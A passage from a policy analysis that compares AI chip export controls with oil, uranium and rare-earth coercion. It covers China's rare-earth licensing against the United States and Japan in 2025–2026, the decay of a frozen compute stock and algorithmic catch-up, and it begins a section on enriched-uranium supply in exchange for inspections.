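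Both arguments assume that newcomers can enter the market. A ban on chips alone leaves a Chinese company free to buy the machines to make its own. If the coalition also withholds the machines, the $10 billion might become $50 billion, or no amount of money might be enough for some years. The invented example also assumes that the company needs a profit. If the Chinese government will pay for the chip regardless, selling China more Nvidia chips does less to discourage its development. Another game-theoretic study, *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, finds that the United States can use its current advantages to force difficult trade-offs on China.

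The case for strict controls is therefore stronger for chipmaking machines than for chips, and it depends on timing. According to ICLE, an American law and economics centre, the main disagreement is over how soon AI will be able to transform economies and armies, and how good Chinese chips will be by then. If that happens within two or three years, a temporary shortage of compute in China could matter a great deal, even if it leads to a strong Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. If it takes fifteen years, the United States may have given up its largest foreign market for a lead that ended too early. CSIS reports that Huawei is testing a prototype EUV machine and hopes to use it for mass production in 2027. ASML needed well over a decade to go from its first prototype to mass production, but Huawei already knows that the method works.

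## China's use of rare earths against the United States and Japan, 2025 and 2026

While the United States was restricting chip exports to China, its factories depended on Chinese rare earths for magnets, jet engines and chipmaking machines. In April 2025 China began to use that dependence to put pressure on the United States through published rules, which it had not done in its 2010 dispute with Japan. Within seven months the United States agreed to a truce and suspended one of its export controls. China put similar pressure on Japan from late 2025, but the Japanese government has made no comparable concession.

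### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require a licence from its commerce ministry to export seven rare earths, most of them heavy, to any country. The list included dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, which goes into heat-resistant coatings for jet engines and into chipmaking machines. China also banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

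Shortages appeared within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth parts. In *As Trump meets Xi, China still holds the upper hand*, Trapnell (2026) describes a chain of disruption among American manufacturers. A carmaker needs very little of these metals, but it can't finish a car without the motors that contain them.

Talks in Geneva and London eased the shortage for a while. Chip restrictions were already part of the bargaining. The United States restricted sales of chip design software to China in May and lifted the restrictions in July, after the London talks.

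### The October rules and the truce

On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its Affiliates Rule into effect. The rule extended the restrictions on companies on American export control lists to any business they own by half or more (DLA Piper, *US trade deal with China update*, 2025). Before that, a listed Chinese company could often buy American goods through an unlisted subsidiary.

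Ten days later China extended its controls to more rare earths, to magnet parts and to the technology for processing the metals. It also restricted some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also claimed authority over some goods that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese materials or equipment, much as the United States does with chips under its foreign direct product rule.

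Three weeks later, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a one-year truce. EY (2025) and The Japan Times (2025) give most of the terms from a White House fact sheet, and Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) lists the Chinese tariffs and port fees.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the October rules and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Suspended the Affiliates Rule |
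| Tariffs | Suspended an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods | Reduced some tariffs on Chinese goods |
| Shipping | Suspended special port fees on American-linked ships | Suspended measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding |

China also agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies and to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments, so the exporter doesn't have to apply each time. The White House claimed these licences would in effect remove the April 2025 controls. But China kept the licensing system, and its officials could still hold up shipments.

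The truce is better evidence of coercion than the release of the fishing captain in 2010, because the exchange was explicit. According to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for China delaying its October controls. But the concession was small, because the rule had been in force for only six weeks and the main American controls on chips stayed in place.

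### The renewal of November 2026

China's deliveries under the truce were uneven. Alper (2026), in *US, Japanese officials discussed China’s yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, reported that China sent no yttrium to the United States in January, May or June 2026, and that factories in several industries had to stop work. One large American company with defence and civilian businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in monthly revenue because it couldn't get a licence. The White House had to intervene with Beijing. Stenlund (2026), in *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*, reported that American officials also warned they might limit jet engine exports to Comac, China's aircraft maker, because the yttrium shortage was affecting production.

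In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed to extend the truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported. The two governments had earlier planned two extensions of six months each. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they settled on two months because of concerns about compliance, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026).

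On 9 November China announced that it would keep its October controls, tariffs and port fees suspended until 10 January. The United States did the same for the Affiliates Rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

On 15 November, three days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen for another summit with Xi, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on renting advanced chips abroad. Greer said that the rule only closed loopholes and that Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate. China's control of rare earths did not stop Washington from issuing a rule that could seriously hurt Chinese AI companies.

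After the summit, Greer said the governments had not agreed on a further extension and that much depended on whether rare earths arrived in the necessary "volume and pace". He expected shipments to increase and said Xi had acknowledged the American requests for licences. Each government was now holding back a restriction on condition that the other did what it had agreed to do.

The United States will need Chinese rare earths for years. Gulf Times' *China’s rare earths dominance overshadows Trump’s talks with Xi* (2026) reported that American output of the two most widely used rare earths had more than tripled since Trump returned to office, but met only 42 per cent of demand. Imports will still supply nearly a quarter of demand in five years. The country processes hardly any heavy rare earths, and its output of them will probably still fall short of demand in 2031. New supply is also slow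 to arrive. MP Materials signed a supply contract with General Motors in 2021 and began delivering magnets made from its own refined metals in September 2026.

### The restrictions on Japan

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested in parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could lead to a Japanese military response. China, which claims Taiwan, demanded that she withdraw the remark, and she refused.

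China stopped sending Japan some metals before it announced any new rule. Its last recorded exports of dysprosium and terbium to Japan were in October 2025, just before Takaichi spoke (The Straits Times, *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan*, 2026). On 6 January 2026, the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and for any use that could strengthen Japan's military. It did not specify the goods, but China's list of dual-use items has more than 1,000 entries (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026).

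On 24 February the ministry barred dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list for stricter licensing checks, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). In late June it extended the ban to 20 more entities, including subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Electric. Chinese authorities had also detained two Fuji Electric group employees in May for allegedly trying to take rare-earth products out of the country, as Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* reported.

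The restrictions affected some products far more than others. The table gives figures from The Straits Times, Japan Today and *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July* (News On Japan). Tungsten is not a rare earth. Carmakers use it in precision cutting tools, and China has about 70 per cent of the world's production capacity.

| Product | Chinese exports to Japan in 2026 |
|---|---|
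| Dysprosium and terbium | None in the year to June |
| Yttrium | About 1 per cent of the 2025 volume by June |
| Tungsten carbide | None for six months to July |
| Rare-earth magnets | 111 tons in July, down 52 per cent on a year earlier |
| Light rare earths | No major disruption |
| Germanium and graphite | No significant change |

China's total magnet exports fell by only 3.6 per cent in July, so a general shortage can't explain the fall in exports to Japan.

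Japanese customs figures show a slightly less complete stoppage. Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026), citing the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*, reports that Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium materials from all countries in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent less than a year earlier, and 204 tons of yttrium, down 74 per cent. The article adds that no dysprosium came from China in four of the six months. A little may have arrived from China in March and April, or China and Japan may classify the materials differently.

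### Company losses, stockpiles and the request for American help

In May and June 2026, Japanese companies mentioned rare earths in nearly 200 filings to the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In more than two-thirds of these, the companies said that export controls were hurting their business or might do so later. The count combines actual losses with possible ones, and it leaves out companies that had nothing to report. In July, however, Sugiyama and Suzuki found from such filings that the shortage was beginning to affect the wider economy (*Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed*, 2026).

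Companies got through the first months by drawing on their stockpiles and using more scrap. Mitsubishi Materials, one of Japan's largest tungsten processors, gets about 70 per cent of its raw material from recycling and wants to reach 100 per cent by 2030. The chairman of Sumitomo Electric, another large processor, praised recycling but said that Japanese manufacturers would certainly have problems if China shut them out. He said Japan would have to talk to the Chinese government.

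The yttrium shortage became the most urgent. By October, yttrium oxide cost $1,150 a kilogram outside China, 179 times its price two years earlier, and about $9 inside China. Price gaps made smuggling very profitable after 2010. This gap lasted despite its size, which suggests that Chinese officials now control exports much more tightly.

The *Financial Times* reported in October that Japanese officials had asked the American government and large American companies to help persuade China to relax its controls, and had warned that Japan could run out of yttrium within months. American companies had their own reason to help, because the US defence industry uses Japanese parts that contain yttrium. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that the controls were meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and its attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times'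 *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026).

The restrictions were still in force at the start of December. At a two-day discussion in November, twelve people, including former senior officials, warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths by company and industry if the restrictions continued, according to *중 수출 규제 지속 땐 日 경제 비상사태* (유, 2026), a South Korean article that cites *Nikkei*.

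### What fifteen years of diversification protected

Japan had spent fifteen years preparing for another cut-off. It had paid for a supplier outside China, the Australian company Lynas, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60. Its companies had learned to recycle rare earths and to use less of them. These measures gave Japan time. An American car factory stopped production within two months of the first licences in 2025, while most of the Japanese companies that mentioned rare earths in mid-2026 still described a risk or a growing cost.

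It is harder to judge how much the new supply of light rare earths helped. Light rare earths kept reaching Japan in 2026, but China had not required licences to export them to any country. China may have left them unrestricted because Japan and others could now get them elsewhere, or it may have chosen to restrict the heavy ones because armed forces need them. Japan's new mines and refineries have therefore not had to replace a lost Chinese supply of light rare earths.

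Heavy rare earths were the gap in supply outside China because China still controlled almost all the ore and refining, and Lynas had only just begun to separate dysprosium. The market is also very small, with Japan's dysprosium materials amounting to just 13 tons, so even a high price brings in little revenue to pay for a refinery.

The risk of a price collapse also discourages investors. Suppose a new plant outside China could produce yttrium for $50 a kilogram. It would earn $1,100 on every kilogram at a price of $1,150, but would lose $41 if China relaxed its controls and the price fell to $9. Few banks would finance a plant whose profits depend on the Chinese government's decisions. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the government was considering price floors, under which a buyer or government guarantees producers a minimum price.

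Japan has also joined a pledge by the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies to get no more than 60 per cent of their rare earths from any one country by 2030. Measured by total imports, Japan had nearly met this target in 2024, a year before China stopped sending it dysprosium. The target will protect members from a similar cut-off only if they apply it to each metal separately. In October 2026 Takaichi and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed to work together to find other suppliers, according to Japan Today's *Japan, Germany leaders target closer ties on critical minerals*.

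### How a licence differs from an embargo

A licensing system keeps trade legal but requires exporters to get permission, whereas an embargo is a general order to stop selling. The exporter states what it wants to sell, who will use it and for what purpose, and the ministry decides case by case whether to approve, refuse or delay.

Export licences let a government choose its targets much more precisely than the Arab oil producers could in 1973. When those producers refused to supply the Netherlands, oil companies redirected other cargoes there. A licence for dysprosium names the final user, so a trader who diverts the metal to a Japanese magnet maker risks losing future licences. China could therefore halve its magnet exports to Japan while its total magnet exports barely changed.

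Licensing also lets officials adjust the pressure and slow approvals without admitting that they are punishing anyone. China's embassy in Washington described the controls as "in line with international practice". *China and Japan aren't talking. Will their rare earth trade go quiet?* (Wong, 2026) quotes Kunihiko Shinoda, a Japanese professor, who sees a growing perception that communication about licensing has become less transparent. China can also bargain openly over licences, which it could not do with the stoppage it denied in 2010. It promised general licences to the United States in the truce, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension of its October rules by only two months.

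The ministry can also learn from the applications which foreign factories need a metal, how much they use and what they make with it. Officials could use this information to find the buyers a delay would hurt most, or to approve just enough exports to keep a factory from closing.

China also loses very little income by withholding these metals. Japan's yttrium imports fell by about 580 tons in the first half of 2026, an amount worth roughly $5 million at the Chinese price of about $9 a kilogram. Losses this small give China no financial reason to give up before its buyers do.

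### Carnegie China's comparison with 1973

Camba (2025) argues in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, a commentary for Carnegie China, that the oil exporters of 1973 could only restrict supply, while China also dominates rare earth refining. Camba adds that the American and Soviet economies were separate during the Cold War, whereas the United States and China now compete inside shared supply chains.

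The events of 2026 support much of this. China used licences to single out Japan, which was not possible with the oil embargo, and the United States could respond by restricting goods that China needed. Camba also predicted that each restriction would lead Western governments to reduce their exposure, and the G7 target and American investments fit that prediction.

Two of his claims are less convincing. He treats 1973 as proof that control of one resource could reorder world politics, but the oil embargo changed prices much more than policies towards Israel. He also writes that stockpiles cannot relieve bottlenecks in refining. Japanese stocks relieved them for months, and rare earths are easier to store than oil because the volumes are small. At its 2025 rate of imports, Japan would need only about 150 tons of dysprosium materials for a year's reserve. Although stockpiles can't replace a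 refinery, they can give a government time to build one or wait out a dispute.

### Why Washington made a concession and Tokyo did not

China wanted the United States to lower tariffs and suspend a new export rule, both of which Trump could do and later reverse. But it wanted Japan's prime minister to retract a public statement about war near Japan. If she had done so under pressure, other governments might have doubted that Japan would help defend Taiwan, and many Japanese voters would have seen her as giving in to a foreign threat.

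The United States also received benefits in return, including soybean purchases and the suspension of Chinese tariffs. Japan would mainly have recovered supplies it had before, and even that was uncertain. Mao's explanation of the controls would give China a reason to deny Japan supplies whatever Takaichi said about Taiwan, because doing so would keep weakening Japan's defence industry. A government that expects the restrictions to continue anyway has little reason to make the concession.

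The speed of the damage probably mattered too. American factories were short of parts within weeks, and the October rules threatened many more industries. Japan had larger reserves, and China kept its restrictions narrow. The Straits Times judged that China was trying to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. The narrow restrictions reduced the risk to China but also gave Takaichi more time to hold out.

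These are only two cases, and China used tariffs and other measures in both, so we can't tell how much each difference between them mattered. Washington made only a limited concession, since it tightened its chip controls during the truce. The shortage in Japan may still get worse, and Takaichi will face more pressure if factories begin to close than she did while they could draw on stockpiles.

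## How soon and how long a chip cut-off hurts, compared with oil and rare earths

A chip cut-off takes longer to hurt than a cut-off of oil or rare earths, and it hurts mostly by letting rivals pull ahead. Ford closed its Chicago factory for lack of rare-earth parts within two months of China requiring licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025. Chinese AI companies lost legal access to Nvidia's best chips in October 2022 but kept releasing new models, partly because they still had the chips they had already bought.

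### The arguments for comparing chips with oil

The fullest version of the argument is *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published in 2025 by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS argues that compute, like oil, is valuable, concentrated, scarce and possible to control. OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. Demand for the best chips far exceeds supply, and a top Nvidia processor costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. IAPS takes the American export rules as evidence that governments can control compute, though imperfectly.

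IAPS also points to the Second World War, when Germany and Japan could not get enough oil and the United States stopped selling it to Japan in 1941. Those shortages mattered so much because ships, aircraft and tanks burned fuel every day. Japan did not give way to the embargo, but went to war within months and seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

The historian Chris Miller argues that chip production is much more concentrated than oil production. In *Chip War* (2022), he writes that Taiwan's chips provide 37 per cent of the computing power the world adds each year, two South Korean companies make 44 per cent of memory chips, and ASML makes all EUV machines (quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*). He finds OPEC's 40 per cent share of oil production unimpressive by comparison. In CKGSB's interview *Bargaining Chips*, he says that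 Saudi Arabia produces less than 15 per cent of the world's oil, while Taiwan makes 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

Miller is right about the concentration, but these are shares of new production. They measure what fraction of new chips a supplier could withhold, and a buyer that already owns many chips may not need more this year.

Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, compare chips and AI with oil for a different reason. They think oil is a better model than nuclear technology because private companies develop chips and AI, and both governments and businesses use them for many purposes. The history of oil therefore offers examples of how governments can regulate such a market. Their recommendations include international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. This advice is meant to keep supplies stable, and it could be sound even if withholding chips is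 a poor way to coerce anyone.

### What happens to a frozen stock of chips

Chips keep working after deliveries stop, so a cut-off hurts a country mainly because other countries keep buying.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. When additions grow this fast for several years, total capacity grows at about the same rate, because recent additions make up most of it. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a country whose stock stays fixed keeps 40 per cent (1/2.5) of its former share after one year, 16 per cent after two and 6.4 per cent after three.

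In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A country with 15 per cent of that would have the equivalent of 2.25 million H100s. Three years after a complete cut-off, it would still have the same amount, but the world would have about 234 million, so the country's share would have fallen to just under 1 per cent.

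The result depends heavily on the growth rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year. At that rate, the country would keep 30 per cent of its former share after one year and 3 per cent after three. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, it would keep 67 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after three.

Chips also fail, but in a fast-growing stock most of them are young. Suppose every chip works for exactly five years and the country's purchases of compute also grew 2.5-fold a year until the cut-off. At the cut-off, about 61 per cent of its compute would be less than a year old, and less than 2 per cent would be more than four years old. The country would lose only 15 per cent of its compute in the first three years after the cut-off, but the rest in the next two.

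Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, writes that AI chips lose value quickly because companies replace them with more efficient ones. A country that can't buy the replacements has little reason to retire a chip that still works, though older chips use more electricity for the same work.

Home production makes a much larger difference than chip failures. Suppose the country starts with 100 units of compute and would have to add 150 in the first year to keep up with the world. Its own factories make 30, a fifth of what it needs, and then increase their output 2.5-fold a year. The country's share of world compute still falls, but it settles at about a fifth of its former level. The table shows the percentage of its former share that the country keeps. The last column assumes that no chips fail.

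| Years after the cut-off | No new chips, none fail | No new chips, each lasts five years | Home factories make a fifth of the chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | 33% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 22% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0% | 21% |

China is closest to the last column because it makes some chips itself and its companies smuggle and rent American ones. Estimates of how many chips it gets from each of these three sources are too uncertain to calculate where its share will settle.

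None of these numbers sets a date by which a government must give in, as dwindling oil stocks would. If demand for AI services triples during a cut-off, companies will have to raise prices, limit how much each customer can use, or offer smaller models. These measures are unpleasant, but ministers can tolerate them for a long time.

The loss of share matters most when AI systems compete directly. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of trading, where the developer of the best model may take most of the profit even if its lead is small. A small lead could matter as much in some kinds of warfare. By contrast, a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays loses nothing when a hospital abroad gets a better model.

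A cut-off could hurt chip factories much faster than it would hurt AI companies. Marciniak, citing the OECD, writes that making a chip can take more than 1,000 steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. A factory that runs out of one essential chemical has to stop. It also needs a steady supply of spare parts and visits from service engineers. A coalition that withheld these supplies could therefore stop some Chinese chip production within months, while the country's data centres kept running on the chips they already had.

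### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

Buyers who lose access to a good can also learn to use less of it. After 1973, the United States required carmakers to roughly double the average fuel economy of new cars by 1985, an improvement of about 6 or 7 per cent a year. After 2010, Japanese magnet makers learned to get up to 30 per cent of their rare earths from factory waste. AI developers have improved the efficiency of their algorithms much faster than carmakers had to improve fuel economy.

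Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast. They combined 1,324 scores that 179 AI models had achieved on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on the compute used to train it, F, as follows:

C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, because a developer trains these with the same methods. On average, k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

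This estimate is very rough. Ho and colleagues got anything from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which Llama family they used. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure for 2023 to 2025 between 16 and 60. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. The commenter argued that these models' developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

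Even a factor of 6 a year would help a cut-off country a great deal. Suppose a leading American company trains a model with 36 times as much compute as any company in that country can gather. A year later, the country's developers would need only 6 times the compute they have to match that model, and after two years they could match it with their existing chips. A shortage of chips therefore delays a country in reaching any fixed capability, such as writing working software or finding security flaws, but does not stop it.

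The American company can use the better algorithms too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more people afford a given capability, and the performance effect gives everyone more capability for the same money. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise 93 per cent of the images in a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5. Someone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a much better program.

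A country with frozen compute would fall about five and a half months further behind the leaders every year, based on estimates by Ho and colleagues. They found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year. After three years, the country's lag would have grown by about 16 months. Ho and colleagues give a range for progress at constant compute, which means the lag could grow by between one and ten months a year.

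Efficiency gains do less to protect a country from a chip cut-off than from an oil embargo. A driver who switches to a car that uses half the fuel can still get to work, so the country needs less oil and has less to fear from an embargo. AI developers have mostly used their efficiency savings to train larger models and serve more customers. IAPS makes this point about DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched GPT-4 more than a year later at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS also disputes the claim that scarcity makes Chinese companies more inventive. It argues that if having few chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs, and universities, which have very little compute, would be discovering a growing share of the best algorithms.

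Efficiency does help followers catch up when better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, an example from Pilz and colleagues, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Once a model is good enough for a job, a country with older chips can do it about as well as anyone else. We don't know how many economic and military uses of AI will reach that point.

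### How much compute one model needs

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credited algorithms with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

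For a large country, 10^26 operations is not very much compute. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed, about 32,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in 90 days. By the CSIS projection, China had 790,000 A800s and H800s at the end of 2025. DeepSeek-V3 needed far less compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the model's final training run at 2.788 million H800-hours, which 2,000 chips could provide in 58 days.

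Export controls are therefore unlikely to stop China from training a model like those of 2026, but they can still limit everything else a company does with its chips. Developers also need chips to run many experiments before the final training run, to improve the model afterwards by letting it practise on tasks, and to serve customers. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

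If algorithms account for more of the leaders' progress than Ho and colleagues estimated, a country whose compute had stopped growing would fall behind more slowly, as long as it could use the same algorithms.

### Whether a country with few chips gets the same gains

Some algorithms work much better with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new method saves 10 per cent of the compute in a small training run but is four times as efficient as the old method in a run 100,000 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them.

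Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in experiments. Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period. Together, the inventions they tested increased the small models' efficiency by a factor of less than 10.

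Most of the missing improvement seems to depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design to reach a modest level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data. They conclude that developers with a lot of compute have gained more from new algorithms than those with little.

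Their largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they had to extrapolate a long way to the size of modern systems. The finding is also more discouraging for a university than for a country like China, which has enough chips to benefit from the transformer. China would miss only the future methods that work best on clusters larger than it can build.

Finding new algorithms takes compute as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

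(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A country with equally good researchers but a fifth of the leader's compute would progress about half as fast as the leader. If the leader's research compute then grew 2.5-fold a year for three years while the country's stayed the same, the country would be progressing about a seventh as fast as the leader. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make a similar assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, so in their model slower growth in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms.

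A follower doesn't have to discover everything itself. Researchers publish some of their methods and change employers, and some companies let anyone download their models. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American models. The estimate that the gap grows by five and a half months a year is reasonable if followers can copy nearly everything, but the gap will probably grow faster if the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

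### How long it takes to build a mine, a refinery or a chip plant

Any country can try to learn how to make AI chips, though it can't find a deposit of them as it might with oil or rare earths. Building a first chip plant takes roughly as long as developing a new source of oil or metals. The large Alaskan and North Sea oil fields took between five and nine years from discovery to first deliveries. Lynas started its rare-earth refinery in Malaysia within two years of getting Japanese funding, although it didn't separate dysprosium commercially until 2025. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and started production there between four and five years later.

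But TSMC already knew how to make the chips and could buy every machine it needed. A country under export controls has to develop the machines as well, and ASML needed well over a decade after the first prototype to finish its EUV machines.

A new chipmaker also has to catch up with rivals that keep improving. New suppliers of oil and rare earths don't have this problem, because North Sea oil was as useful in 1985 as Saudi oil, and dysprosium is the same whoever refines it. A plant that learns in 2028 to make the best chips of 2022 is still six years behind. China's SMIC began making 7-nanometre chips in 2022, four years after TSMC. In July 2025 Miller put SMIC five to six years behind despite a decade of government investment, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). By this rough measure, SMIC has improved a great deal without getting any closer to TSMC.

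Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' computing power per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips five to six years behind provide about a sixth to an eighth as much per dollar. The disadvantage may be smaller, because some of the improvement came from better chip design, which Huawei can do itself.

A cost disadvantage of this size would ruin a private company, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a government. Stalin's government mined uranium ore that was far too poor for a private company. China could likewise decide to pay for expensive chips and the electricity to run them, but it can't quickly buy enough manufacturing capacity.

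TSMC will also keep its lead only as long as it keeps improving. If engineers reach the physical limit on how small circuits can be, followers could catch up without speeding up. Nobody knows when that will happen, and better packaging and chip design could keep the best chips improving for some time afterwards.

Once a country has learned to make good chips, the supplier may find it hard to regain its power. Saudi Arabia won back customers in 1986 because its oil was cheap to produce, and Molycorp went bankrupt when rare-earth prices fell. A Chinese chipmaker would be safer from low prices because its government can keep foreign chips out, as it did with Nvidia's in 2025. Its engineers would also improve with each generation of chips they made. Much of China's power over rare earths comes from skill in refining, which other countries can also learn through practice.

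### Oil, uranium ore, rare earths and chips compared

OPEC controlled about half of the world's oil supply in 1973, according to PE Media Network's *OPEC and the post-war evolution of the oil industry, part 1*. The United States and its partners control a much larger share of the advanced chip supply, but withholding chips does its damage over years.

In this respect, chips are closer to uranium ore than to oil. The American government also withheld uranium to delay a rival, which needed only a fixed amount to build its first bomb. But one bomb was enough to end the American monopoly, while a country that trains one excellent AI model may still have far fewer chips than its rival to run it on.

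| | How much could the supplier control? | How soon did a cut-off hurt? | How soon did substitutes come? | What did the supplier demand and obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1973 | OPEC had about 50% of world supply; its Arab members withheld 7.5% of world output | Within weeks | New oil from 1975; about 12 years to bring down the price | Demanded Israeli withdrawal from all land captured in 1967; obtained friendlier statements and perhaps more urgent American diplomacy |
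| Uranium ore, 1943–1949 | 97% of output from existing producers, but only 35% of the large deposits that were costliest to mine | At once, because the Soviet project had almost no uranium | German stocks in 1945; Eastern European mines by 1947 | Named no price for ore; delayed the Soviet bomb by an unknown amount |
| Rare earths, 2010 and 2025–2026 | About 97% of world output in 2010; nearly all heavy rare earths in 2025 | Within two months for some American factories in 2025; more slowly in Japan | A few years for light rare earths; heavy ones still scarce | A captain's release in 2010, for disputed reasons; a suspended export rule and lower tariffs from Washington in 2025; no retraction from Tokyo |
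| AI chips, since 2022 | Nvidia sells 86% of AI chips; Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors; ASML makes all EUV machines | Gradually, as rivals add chips | Weaker Chinese chips already; no equal to TSMC's best so far | Named no concession for the best chips; the best Chinese models remain some months behind |

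## Supply in return for rules: enriched uranium from 1954 and the same proposal for AI chips

In the 1940s the United States tried to keep uranium ore away from other countries, but from 1954 it supplied enriched uranium to countries that promised to use it peacefully and accepted inspections. Some researchers now propose a similar exchange for AI chips. When the American export controls began in 2022, they gave China no way to regain access to the best chips. Under the proposed exchange, a country could buy them if it regulated its AI developers and let outsiders check that it did.

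### How enrichment works

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 2 to 4 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent or more. The first large American plants raised the share by gaseous diffusion. They turned uranium into a gas and pumped it through a long series of porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they crossed the barriers a little more easily. Milan notes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit.

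Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Suppose a plant begins with 1,000 uranium atoms, of which 7 are uranium-235, and loses none of the 7. It has to remove about 767 of the other atoms to reach 3 per cent, but only about 225 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants leave some uranium-235 in the waste. By the standard formula, which allows for this, a country that starts with 3 per cent reactor fuel is spared about three-fifths of the work of making bomb material.

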